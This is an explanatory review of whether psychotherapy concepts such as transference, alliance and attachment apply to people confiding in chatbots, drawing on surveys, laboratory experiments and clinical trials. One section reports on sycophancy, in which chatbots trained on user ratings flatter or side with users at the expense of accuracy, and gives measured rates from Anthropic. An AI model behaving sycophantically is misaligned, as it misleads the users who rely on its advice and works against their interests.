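# Transference toward AI systems and what research on the therapeutic alliance predicts

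## What transference and alliance mean, and who confides in chatbots

In psychotherapy, transference concerns what a patient brings from earlier relationships into the one with a therapist, and the therapeutic alliance concerns how well the two work together. Psychologists now ask whether either idea fits conversations with chatbots, since many people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, a friend or nobody. Alex Suarez, a 74-year-old retired psychologist in Washington State, was sceptical of AI until a chatbot gave her a rich answer about an owl she had heard calling at night. According to Newsday, she now records her dreams with AI, sometimes asks it to help analyse them, and says she feels grateful to a machine.

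### The terms and where they came from

Transference means applying feelings and expectations formed in earlier important relationships to a new person, such as a therapist. A patient whose father mocked every mistake may hear mockery in a therapist's neutral question and begin to hide mistakes from the therapist too. Countertransference means the therapist's emotional reactions to the patient, such as irritation at being treated as a bully week after week.

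Sigmund Freud set out the idea of transference in 1905, in his case history of a young woman he called Dora, who broke off her analysis after about eleven weeks. Freud decided afterwards that she had come to see in him a family friend who had made sexual advances to her, that she had left as a kind of revenge on that man, and that he had missed this at the time. He first treated transference as an obstacle. Later he made it the main material of analysis, because he thought the patient was reliving the old relationship in the room, where the analyst could examine it. His evidence was his own reading of his cases. Dora never confirmed his interpretation, and experiments on transference came much later.

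Freud also noticed that some of a patient's friendly feelings kept the treatment going. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychoanalysts Elizabeth Zetzel and Ralph Greenson gave this cooperative side its own name, and Greenson argued that a patient's reasonable wish to work with the analyst differs from the revival of old feelings. In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin extended the idea beyond psychoanalysis. He defined the working alliance as agreement between patient and therapist on goals and tasks, together with the bond between them, and argued that every kind of therapy has one.

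A woman who has stopped using the underground after a panic attack might have the goal of riding to work again by spring. Her tasks may be to travel one stop each day and to write down what she feared and what happened. The bond is the trust and liking she needs to try this at her therapist's suggestion. One part can be strong while another is weak, since she may like the therapist a good deal but think the exercises pointless. Bordin's definition is also easy to turn into questionnaires, so researchers have thousands of alliance scores and far fewer measurements of transference.

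A rupture is a strain or breakdown in the alliance, which shows when the patient pulls back or complains. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, stress that even a good alliance has periods of tension, because therapists have to challenge patients. A rupture that therapist and patient acknowledge and resolve can leave the alliance stronger.

Attachment is a separate concept, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed from the ties between infants and their caregivers. An attachment bond is a lasting tie to a particular figure whom a person seeks for closeness, comfort and security, and misses when they are absent. Missing the figure is one of four functions researchers look for. Someone can have an excellent working alliance with a therapist for eight sessions and not miss the therapist afterwards.

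People confided in a computer program long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, which searched a typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence back as a question. A user who typed that she was unhappy might get a question about how long she had been unhappy. Its best-known script imitated a therapist who mostly reflects the patient's own words, a role a program can play without knowing anything about the world. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few lines with it. The story is good evidence that someone can want to talk in private to a program that does very little, but it is weak evidence of transference because nothing in it suggests that she took ELIZA for anyone from her past.

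### Four kinds of chatbot

Today's successors to ELIZA differ in how they work and what their makers want from them. Scripted therapy chatbots, such as the early versions of Woebot and Wysa, lead users through exercises along prewritten decision trees. Generative therapy chatbots compose each reply with a language model adapted for treatment. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, 2026) gives the example of Therabot, a Dartmouth College system trained on cognitive behavioural techniques and the first of its kind to go through a randomised trial. Companion apps such as Replika act as a friend or partner. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were not built as therapy, but they will discuss a divorce as well as a tax form or a line of code.

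Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) stress in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* that evidence about one kind of chatbot does not automatically carry over to another. A scripted chatbot cannot answer an unexpected complaint, and it can agree with a delusion only if someone wrote the agreement into the script. A general-purpose assistant can do both without a script. Most people who confide in a chatbot do not use one built for mental health, yet Hudon and colleagues add that the evidence of users feeling an alliance comes mainly from those purpose-built chatbots.

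Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers American adults who use language models for personal, social or entertainment purposes. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Bernaerts surveyed 349 Belgians who used chatbots for mental health support. Among them, 96% of the students and 87% of the general public chose ChatGPT, while Replika and Character.AI were each below 3% in both groups. None of the listed answers included Woebot, Wysa or Therabot. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through LinkedIn or newspapers, so the exact percentages matter less than the wide gap between ChatGPT and the other services. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that 69% of young people who seek support from chatbots use general-purpose programs.

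One survey, however, found that more users of digital mental health tools had used apps made for mental health (60%) than general-purpose chatbots (46%). The Bipartisan Policy Center polled 1,000 registered US voters in December 2025, and TechTarget's *Comfort, affordability top drivers of digital mental health tool use* reports the results. The 60% figure also covers apps that hold no conversation, so it doesn't show how many people used therapy chatbots.

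### How many people confide in them

Estimates of how many people confide in chatbots range from a tenth of adults to more than half, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which found in February 2026 that 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. In Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of people aged 18 to 29 said they got emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those over 64.

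Three months later, an Elon University survey put the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but its much wider definition included anyone who had used a language model for amusement. Between a third and a half of that 27%, depending on the question's wording, talked to AI about their feelings or personal problems. That is roughly 9 to 14% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure, so the two surveys probably describe much the same population. The 27% should not be taken as the share of Americans with an AI confidant. Within the Elon group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.

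Surveys that count only people who already use AI give higher shares. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress did so. For *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries. The share who used AI for emotional support ranged from 20% to 59% by country.

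For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,028 people in a sample matched to the census. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, a news story about the same survey, puts the use of bots designed as friends or romantic partners at 5%. Many of the third who used AI for emotional purposes did so only a few times. Attachment, if it forms, is more likely among the small group who do so every day.

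Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share had counselling from a professional. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

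Much of this happens in private, and some of it alongside therapy. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young people who sought such advice had told no one. More than half of Bernaerts's students were or had been in psychological treatment, and 83% of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Therapists do seem to be aware of some AI use. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, as many as 77% reported that their patients use AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The Belgian students most often said they used a chatbot because it was always available (63%), easier to talk to than a real person (47%) and anonymous (33%). None of these reasons requires an old relationship pattern, though finding people hard to talk to may well stem from past relationships.

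### Training on ratings, and sycophancy

How an assistant responds to these users depends partly on how its developer trained it. The developer first trains a language model to predict text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular way of responding to people. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences and adjusts the assistant until it produces answers that the second model scores highly. Ratings from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up clicks, can also be used in this process. AI systems now do part of the grading too. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a process in which Claude writes two answers to an invented request for relationship advice, and a separate copy of Claude grades them against a written account of how the model should behave.

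Ratings are flawed because people give them on the spot. Someone who has just described a quarrel with her husband may prefer the answer that takes her side, even if it harms the marriage. Training on such preferences pushes a model towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude in March and April 2026, and in 25% of those about relationships.

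Cadena and colleagues describe today's chatbots as pleasers by design, which validate and flatter users to keep them. Anthropic's figures suggest that sycophancy is less uniform, appearing in a minority of conversations and mostly on the topics a therapist would hear most about. Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product, so the true rate could be higher. It also reported that the rate on relationship questions halved between two versions of Claude alongside targeted training, which would be odd if developers simply wanted flattery. In RAND's survey, 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect flattery more than good guidance.

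### How to read r and d

Studies of therapy and of chatbots report most of their results as one of two numbers. The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities go together across people, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If alliance scores and improvement correlate at r = 0.30, differences in alliance account for 9% (r squared) of the differences in improvement. If both measures also follow a bell curve, about 60% of the patients with an above-median alliance improve more than the median patient, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

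The standardised difference, d, compares two groups. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If people on a waiting list average 13 points on a depression questionnaire, people who used a chatbot average 10, and the standard deviation is 6, then d = 0.5. The average chatbot user is doing better than about 69% of the waiting list. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the matching values for r are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Some studies calculate d from the same people before and after treatment. Those values are usually larger because they include improvement that would have happened anyway.

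Neither a d nor a correlation establishes a cause by itself. A d from a randomised trial supports a causal reading because participants were assigned to groups by chance, which is not true of a correlation from a survey. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gault notes that the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led the young people to use chatbots, whether the chatbots had affected their social lives, or whether something else had caused both.

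## How past relationships shape a new one: evidence from therapy and the laboratory

Most of what therapists believe about transference comes from listening to patients. A therapist may notice that a patient treats her much as he treats his father, but listening alone can't show why, since he might be wary of everybody by temperament. Since 1990, psychologists have run experiments in which they control whether a stranger resembles someone from a participant's life. Later, psychiatrists in Norway randomly assigned patients to therapy with or without talk about transference.

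### From a stored picture to a matching response

Andersen and Chen (2002), in *The Relational Self*, describe transference as an if-then process. People keep in memory a detailed picture of each significant other, which includes anyone who has mattered a good deal to them, such as a parent, a close friend or a former partner. Each picture is linked to a memory of what they are like around that person. If somebody new resembles one of these people, the picture comes to mind, usually without their noticing, and they use it to fill in what they do not yet know about the newcomer.

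A patient whose father mocked every mistake might have a new therapist who pauses before answering, as his father did. The pause cues him to assume that she is impatient too, though she has shown no impatience, and he feels the old dread. Because he expects mockery, he gives short, guarded answers. She gets so little back that she asks more pointed questions, which sound to him like mockery. By the end of the hour, her behavior has given him some real evidence for what he already believed.

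Andersen and Miranda (2000), in *Transference*, keep only part of Freud's account. They accept that old relationships reappear in new ones, but know of no evidence that the content comes from unconscious sexual conflicts. They also think transference happens in ordinary life, where it is often harmless. For example, someone may give a new colleague the benefit of the doubt because the colleague laughs like a beloved brother. An experiment that supports transference in this sense therefore doesn't support the rest of psychoanalysis.

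### Luborsky's method for reading transcripts

Clinicians who listen to the same patient often disagree about the patient's relationship pattern. The American psychologist Lester Luborsky devised the Core Conflictual Relationship Theme method to get around this problem, and according to *The Functional Psychotherapy Approach*, he intended it to measure transference. The method uses the patient's own stories about dealings with other people, including the therapist.

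Trained readers mark these stories in a transcript. Other raters then score each story for what the patient wished for, how the other person responded or might have responded, and how the patient reacted. They stay close to the patient's words and avoid interpretation. *Observing the determinants of the psychotherapeutic process in depressive disorders* defines the theme as the most typical wish, response from the other person and reaction from the patient across at least ten stories.

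*Core conflictual relationship theme* (Tallberg, Ulberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient whose old friend came round unannounced for coffee. The patient pretended to enjoy the visit but wanted to read a book, and felt resentful, but also guilty because the friend had been a great help in the past. The patient felt unable to tell him, expecting that he would not understand and would be sad. The method divides this episode into a wish (to be free of the visitor), an expected response from the other person (sadness), and the patient's own response (resentment and guilt). It has a standard list of eight categories for each part, and the nearest matches here are a wish to be distant and avoid conflicts, an other who is upset, and a self who opposes and hurts others. The last category fits badly, because the patient hid the resentment and hurt nobody. Standard categories let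 researchers compare patients, but they lose much of the detail.

Suppose the same patient says in a later session that she agreed to an extra appointment she didn't want, because refusing would have hurt the therapist, and that she resented it all week. A rater would give this story much the same three scores. Luborsky's method assumes that such repetition is typical.

Raters agree reasonably well. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In Luborsky's early work on transcripts from 35 patients, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.70, with partial credit for near misses. Tallberg and colleagues tried a quicker version, scored directly from interviews without partial credit, and got an average of 0.41. Agreement was lowest on wishes (0.33), perhaps because patients seldom state them outright, so raters have to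 guess.

It is less certain how closely the theme with the therapist matches the theme with others. Høglend's 2014 review, *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy*, describes an overlap, a weaker claim than Luborsky's. Patients often react to one therapist in several different ways over a course of treatment, and the therapist's actual behaviour influences these reactions.

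Some overlap would also occur by chance, because many people want the same things. *Core Interpersonal Patterns in Complex Trauma and the Process of Change* follows three patients through therapy, and midway through, all three mainly wished to be respected. A match between a woman's theme with her therapist and her theme with her sister is therefore evidence of transference only if it is closer than the match between her theme and a stranger's.

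Even a close match between a patient's past relationships and her relationship with her therapist would not show that the first shaped the second. Høglend points out that much of the continuity in personality from childhood to adulthood may be genetic, and cites heritability estimates of 0.40 to 0.60 for borderline personality disorder. A patient could expect rejection from both her mother and her therapist without having transferred that expectation from one to the other.

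### Strangers who resemble someone

Experiments can separate these explanations because the researcher controls the resemblance. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* (Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues, 2016) reviews 25 years of these experiments, many from Susan Andersen's laboratory at New York University. In the usual design, participants first describe a significant other in short sentences, such as "she plays the flute", half of them favourable and half unfavourable. Weeks later they return for what they believe is an unrelated study and read a description of a new person that mixes a few of their own sentences with irrelevant ones.

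Each participant in the control group reads sentences that someone in the experimental group wrote about their own significant other. Both groups therefore read the same descriptions, but the descriptions resemble the reader's own significant other only in the experimental group. Any difference between the groups cannot come from some traits, such as playing the flute, being more likeable than others.

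Afterwards, participants say how sure they are that they read various statements, some of which are true of the significant other but never appeared in the description. If a woman's sister knits and is very self-confident, and the new person knits, the woman is more likely to misremember reading that the new person is self-confident.

Because people may remember their own sentences better than other people's, Andersen and others also had participants describe someone who mattered little to them, or a social type, and used those sentences to describe other strangers. The false memories were stronger when the sentences came from descriptions of significant others. They appeared even when researchers showed the features too briefly for participants to read consciously, and they persisted for weeks.

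Ordinary memory probably explains part of this. *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* (2021) used pairs of strangers' faces that had been blended with a shared third face to make them look alike. Participants applied what they had learned about one face to its lookalike more often than to an unrelated face, and more often wrongly believed they had learned it about that second face during training. This happened without any past relationship. The comparison with less important acquaintances suggests that significant others add something to this general tendency, though perhaps not a separate mechanism.

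Andersen and Baum (1994), in *Transference in Interpersonal-Relations*, extended the work from memory to feelings. Across the later studies, participants liked a stranger more if he resembled someone they loved than someone they disliked. When he resembled a loved one, they also expected him to accept them, and in one study they moved their chairs closer to where he was going to sit. The false memories appeared whether or not participants liked the person he resembled.

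Old relationships are rarely all good or all bad, and people's reactions to strangers who remind them of those relationships are mixed too. In one experiment, Andersen's team recruited people whose parent had abused them and introduced a stranger who resembled that parent. The participants' faces brightened at first, as other participants' did. Yet they expected more rejection than the control group, cared less whether the stranger liked them, and felt worse. In another experiment, the stranger resembled a loved relative who had never given enough affection. Participants became more hostile, and those who became most hostile worked longest at a task they believed would make people like them. A general tendency to trust or distrust strangers doesn't explain such specific reactions.

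Andersen and colleagues cite only one experiment for the last step, in which the newcomer begins to behave as expected. Researchers gave participants a description of a stranger, who did not know about it, and the two then talked by telephone. Independent judges, who heard only the stranger's half of the conversation, thought he sounded warmer when the description resembled someone the participant liked than when it resembled someone the participant disliked. The difference disappeared when the description resembled nobody the participant knew.

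Other researchers have used faces instead of sentences. In Kraus and Chen's *Facial-Feature Resemblance Elicits the Transference Effect* (2010), participants saw a photograph of a partner they were about to meet. If the face resembled a significant other, they assumed that the partner shared that person's qualities. However, the participants had chosen the resembling photographs themselves at an earlier session, and may have chosen attractive faces for people they loved.

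Günaydin, Zayas and colleagues (2012), in *I like you but I don't know why*, avoided that problem by making the faces on a computer. They photographed 30 couples and blended each partner's face in equal parts with each of 12 strangers' faces. Two to four weeks later, participants saw these 12 blends and 12 made from someone else's partner, for half a second each, and judged whether each person was trustworthy, intelligent and so on. The 57 participants with usable data favoured the faces that resembled their own partner (d = 0.55, where d is the distance of the average preference from no preference). Nearly all of the effect came from women (d = 0.87, compared with 0.12 for men). The effect in women remained when the researchers excluded everyone who said a face had reminded them of their partner.

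Earlier studies had found no such gap between men and women. Men may need a more obvious cue, or the gap may be due to chance in a small sample. People who were happier with their partner showed a stronger preference, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't explain it. The possibility that people just like a certain kind of nose is harder to rule out, although the researchers think this unlikely.

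All these experiments concern first impressions. A participant spends minutes with a few sentences or a photograph, while a patient has months to find out what a therapist is really like. The experiments are good evidence that resemblance causes transference, but they don't show how long it lasts when evidence contradicts it.

### Trials of transference interpretation

In psychodynamic therapy, which explores feelings and patterns that patients may not be fully aware of, therapists often try to supply that contrary evidence by talking about the transference. *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Høglend et al., 2006) describes a patient who gets headaches because a colleague isn't doing her share of the work. A therapist might remark that it is hard to tell the colleague so. A therapist making a transference interpretation would ask whether the patient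 also feels that the therapist isn't doing his share, and finds that hard to say.

Clinicians argued for a century about whether transference interpretations help. In *When Is Transference Work Useful in Dynamic Psychotherapy?*, a commentary on the Norwegian trial, Gabbard (2006) observed that the field had many theories about how therapy works and few data. In 1991, William Piper and colleagues studied 64 patients in 20-session therapies and found that more transference interpretations were associated with worse symptoms and functioning afterwards (r = −0.58). Høglend's review includes eight studies with results in the same direction, Piper's among them, and two that found no association.

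Frequent interpretation of a patient's feelings towards the therapist may make the patient feel anxious or criticised, and so rupture the alliance. But therapists also interpret more when a patient is hostile and treatment is already going badly, which would produce the same correlation. In an earlier study of 43 patients, Høglend's group deliberately varied the number of interpretations, and patients who received roughly six a session did worse than those who received roughly one. This makes harm from frequent interpretation more plausible, although the team calls the study only quasi-experimental.

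The 2006 trial randomly assigned 100 patients with depression, anxiety, personality disorders or relationship problems to one of two groups for a year of weekly therapy. Therapists aimed for one to three transference interpretations a session in the first group and discussed only the patient's relationships outside therapy in the second. The same seven therapists treated both groups, so differences in their skill could not favour either group. Raters listened to 447 recorded sessions and scored the use of transference techniques at 8.1 in the first group and 0.9 in the second.

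Both groups improved a great deal, and by the same amount on average. They differed only when the team divided patients by their lifelong pattern of relationships. Clinicians had rated this pattern before treatment by asking, for instance, whether the patient had ever had a stable, mutual relationship. The 44 patients with poorer relationships did better with transference interpretations than without them (d = 0.54 on a scale of psychological functioning). The 55 with better relationships did not benefit from the interpretations and may have done very slightly worse with them.

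Clinicians had taught the opposite, that in a short therapy only patients capable of mature relationships could examine their relationship with the therapist without finding it too frightening. Høglend and colleagues had predicted the same. A likely reason they were wrong is that people with a history of bad relationships tend to have trouble with the therapist too, by avoiding him or depending on him heavily, so they have more to gain from talking about it.

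The evidence for this is only suggestive. The advantage had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because the team had chosen a looser threshold than usual in advance. Clinicians scored the patients on a scale the team had developed, and patients' own reports of their problems with other people showed no such pattern. Over three more years of follow-up, the advantage held for the first year and then shrank to a d of 0.37, too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size. However, only 28% of the patients with poorer relationships who had received interpretations consulted a mental health professional in those three years, compared with 58% of those who had not received them. Høglend told Psychiatric News that the findings could have far-reaching implications for training therapists if others replicated them. *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* (Siegel,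 Binder and colleagues, 2020) reports a later analysis of the same trial, in which the benefit was large among women with poor relationships.

The closest thing to a replication, *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)* (Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues, 2021), had mixed results. In it, 69 depressed Norwegians aged 16 to 18 received up to 28 sessions of therapy, with or without transference interpretation. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, the same functioning scale. Their depression scores were similar at the end of treatment but diverged over the following year. At the end of that year, the transference group averaged 7.1 on a clinician-rated scale and the other group 12.3 (d of about 0.7).

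That would matter a good deal to a depressed teenager, but only 43 of the 69 patients had a score on that scale at one year. The team had hoped to recruit 100 patients, and with 69 it had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference on the main outcome. The result fits the adult trial in one respect, since a moderate dose of interpretation did patients no noticeable harm on average in either trial.

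None of these trials tests whether transference exists, because a patient might benefit from talking frankly about her therapist even if her feelings about him did not come from past relationships. Andersen's experiments are much better evidence that old relationships shape new ones, and the predictions for chatbots are based mostly on them.

### Predictions for chatbots

If people transfer old relationships onto chatbots, they should react differently to the same chatbot, and their past relationships should explain the differences. For example, when the chatbot suggests another way to see a quarrel, one user will take it as an attack and another as help. Before the first conversation, a researcher could use Luborsky's method to identify each user's theme from ten stories about people. That theme should predict how the user describes the chatbot better than another user's theme does. The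 chatbot's replies would have to be the same for everyone, because a hostile user may otherwise get cooler replies, much as participants did from the stranger on the telephone. If nearly all users feel the same warmth towards a friendly chatbot, its design is enough to explain their reaction without transference.

A chatbot's resemblance to someone from the user's past should trigger transference. If a chatbot shares a few traits with a user's mother, such as a pet phrase or a habit of correcting grammar, the user should assume it has other traits of hers that it has never shown. The same chatbot should have no such effect on a user whose mother was quite different. Andersen's control group carries over directly, since the same chatbot could resemble someone from one participant's past and no one from another's. General warmth counts as a cue only if it is characteristic of a particular person.

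The reaction should also persist when people know the partner is new. Andersen's participants knew they had never met the person they were reading about, but they still misremembered and liked or disliked that person because of a resemblance to someone they knew, such as a sister. So a reminder that a chatbot has no shared past with the user should make little difference. But the participants believed the stranger was human, so a reminder that the chatbot is a machine might weaken the reaction. An experiment would need to give the two reminders separately.

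## Whether people transfer old relationship patterns onto chatbots

Whether a machine can provoke transference at all is a question that clinicians have argued about far more than anyone has tested.

### The clinicians' dispute

Holohan and Fiske (2021), in *Like I’m Talking to a Real Person*, made an early case that people can transfer old relationship patterns onto chatbots. They imagine a patient who feels safe with a therapy chatbot because it won't judge her. Her mother's harsh judgment made her suffer, but she still thinks her mother's opinion counts. Because the chatbot never judges her, it may seem to have no authority, and she ends up treating it with disdain. Her disdain comes from her history with her mother, even though the chatbot is nothing like her mother.

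Holohan and Fiske knew of no studies of transference to AI when they wrote. They cited only a few remarks from people in chatbot trials, including one from a Woebot user who hoped the two of them would be friends forever. Such a remark is evidence of affection, but it doesn't show where the affection came from.

Later writers have gone further. Kaluževičiūtė, in *Sitting Closely Yet Never Touching*, argues that people already re-enact old relationships with ChatGPT. In her account, one user approaches it as an all-knowing comforter while another finds it critical or punitive, but she gives no cases. The French psychologist Rabeyron (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, also considers what transference to an AI analyst would be like.

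On this view, transference needs only the patient's expectations and something to trigger them. Laboratory work supports this claim. In most of Andersen's experiments, participants read a few sentences about a stranger who did not exist, so nothing in the stranger's mind could have influenced their reactions.

In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, a survey of mental health professionals in several countries, psychodynamic therapists were emphatic that transference and countertransference require a human therapist. The reasoning, as Novák summarises it in *Not Therapists, But Therapy*, is that without a therapist who has a mind of their own, the transference stays inside the user's head and nobody can work through it. Working through means going over an old pattern each time it recurs with the therapist, until the patient can respond differently.

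Govrin (2025) argues in *Beyond the black box* that a chatbot has no body, so it can't sit with a patient in silence or pick up tension in the room. It also has no countertransference, so it can't notice that a patient is making it angry and wonder why. Its constant availability spares patients the frustration of waiting for the next session, but Govrin thinks learning to bear that frustration is part of the treatment.

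Govrin adds that a chatbot has no unconscious, but his argument here is weaker. He relies on the psychoanalyst Ignacio Matte-Blanco, who held that the unconscious treats a relation as identical to its reverse, so that if John is Peter's father, Peter is also John's father. Govrin says algorithms cannot think this way because they run on ordinary logic. But a program that runs on ordinary logic can write a dream in which a son is his own father's father. In any case, the patient is the one who transfers, and the patient has an unconscious.

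The psychoanalyst Todd Essig fits neither camp. In *Will Love for Learning Matter Anymore?*, he proposes the term "techno-subjunctive" for a state in which users feel understood and loved by a chatbot while knowing, more or less clearly, that it is a machine. He denies that they simply project a person onto it, because the chatbot's behavior also shapes the experience. But he agrees with Govrin that psychotherapy requires another person who cares.

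Both camps accept that users bring expectations to a chatbot, and much of their dispute is over whether to call this transference or projection. Their substantive disagreement is about whether an old pattern can change without a second person who has feelings about it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to one of two chatbots for several months. One would point out the pattern whenever it appeared in the conversation, for example by remarking that the user seems to expect the chatbot to be annoyed. The other would discuss only the user's relationships with people, as therapists did in the comparison group of the Norwegian trial.

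If users of the first chatbot came to expect less rejection from friends and partners, working through would be possible without countertransference. If only patients whose human therapists made the same remarks changed in this way, Govrin's side would have the better case. The trial would have to be large because the benefit of such remarks is uncertain even with human therapists.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

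In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The study was not designed to test transference, but it does show how people relate to a chatbot. It treated attachment as one of four conditions that might make such distortion more likely.

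To protect privacy, the team had models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described what it found. The team then grouped similar descriptions and had a model summarise each group. On the attachment scale, "moderate" meant that the AI was substituting for a human relationship, as when a user says it understands her better than anyone. "Severe" meant that users no longer knew who they were without it.

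Moderate or severe attachment was rare, appearing in 4,150 conversations, or about one in 360 of the total. Severe attachment alone appeared in fewer, but still more than one in 10,000. These are shares of conversations, not people, and about 40% of all the conversations concerned software, so the rate among personal conversations must be higher. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, where one level separates a pleasant routine from a substitute for human company.

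Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, followed by a romantic partner and then a friend. Substitute family member was among the rarer roles. The vast majority were attached to the AI itself, while a smaller group were attached to a character they had invented, with a name and a backstory. In one group of severe cases, users kept files of anniversaries and shared memories so that their partner would persist across conversations, and more than half said the relationship was real, not role-play.

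A separate analysis covered 539 conversations that the model had flagged for how users handled authority. Users most often looked up to Claude as an expert or mentor. Some called it "Master", and a few treated it as divine. Parent and partner roles, with names such as "Mommy" or "Daddy", were the least common.

Family roles are uncommon, which suggests that users do not often openly cast chatbots as their parents. This is only weak evidence against transference, since a patient can react to a therapist as he did to his father without ever calling him a father. The common roles also match what Claude does when it listens and gives advice. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation and knew nothing about users' earlier relationships, so they could not link the roles to those relationships.

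### Attachment style as a predictor

Studies of attachment style do measure how users approach their other relationships. People high in attachment anxiety fear abandonment and want a lot of reassurance. People high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and prefer to rely on themselves. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) points out that attachment theory already extends to pets, so attachment may not require a human partner.

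Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an attachment questionnaire to 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and examined 19,930 messages from those who shared usable chat histories (*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*). Heng and Zhang surveyed 504 people in China and counted use as problematic when it was addictive and harmed daily life (*Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*). Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 Americans, about half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54 (*Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*).

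| Study | Outcome | Correlation with attachment anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Emotional engagement with ChatGPT | 0.40 |
| | Emotional words in messages | 0.31 |
| | Number of messages | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Heng and Zhang | Emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.50 |
| | Problematic use | 0.48 |
| Greenwood and Shang | Finding chatbots easier to talk to than people | 0.15 |
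| | Comfort from chatbots, frequency of use | No significant link |

At a correlation of 0.40, about 63% of users with above-median anxiety would also be above the median in emotional engagement. At 0.15, the figure is 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The higher values in the Chinese survey may be partly an effect of its questionnaires. Its scores for emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.80, so the two scales may be measuring nearly the same thing.

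The word counts are more convincing because they don't depend on what people say about themselves. Even users high in anxiety mostly wanted help with homework, but one asked ChatGPT, "Can you please love me?" But Wang and colleagues did not compare these messages with what the same people write to friends, and anxious people may use more emotional words with everybody.

All three surveys measured all their variables at about the same time. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* cautions that such studies can show that variables are related but not which came first, so insecurity may come before heavy chatbot use, develop alongside it, or share a cause with it. A study that followed users over time gives less support to the link. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), attachment scores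 predicted loneliness but not emotional dependence on the chatbot (coefficient 0.04, standard error 0.04). Earlier use of companion apps did predict dependence (coefficient 0.12). The analysis used one overall attachment score, which could hide an effect specific to anxiety.

Even a solid link with attachment anxiety would not amount to transference. Someone who transferred a fear of rejection onto ChatGPT would expect it to let her down. Wang and colleagues surveyed young ChatGPT users and found that the anxious ones instead felt more understood by it and trusted its information more. They seem to get from the chatbot what they miss in people, which compensates for an old pattern rather than repeating it. Avoidant users come closer to repeating one, since they trusted ChatGPT less, but the effect was small (a standardised coefficient of −0.15). There are also exceptions among anxious users.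 *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani, 2025) cites research in which people anxious about their relationship with an AI craved its reassurance and feared an inadequate answer.

### Other explanations

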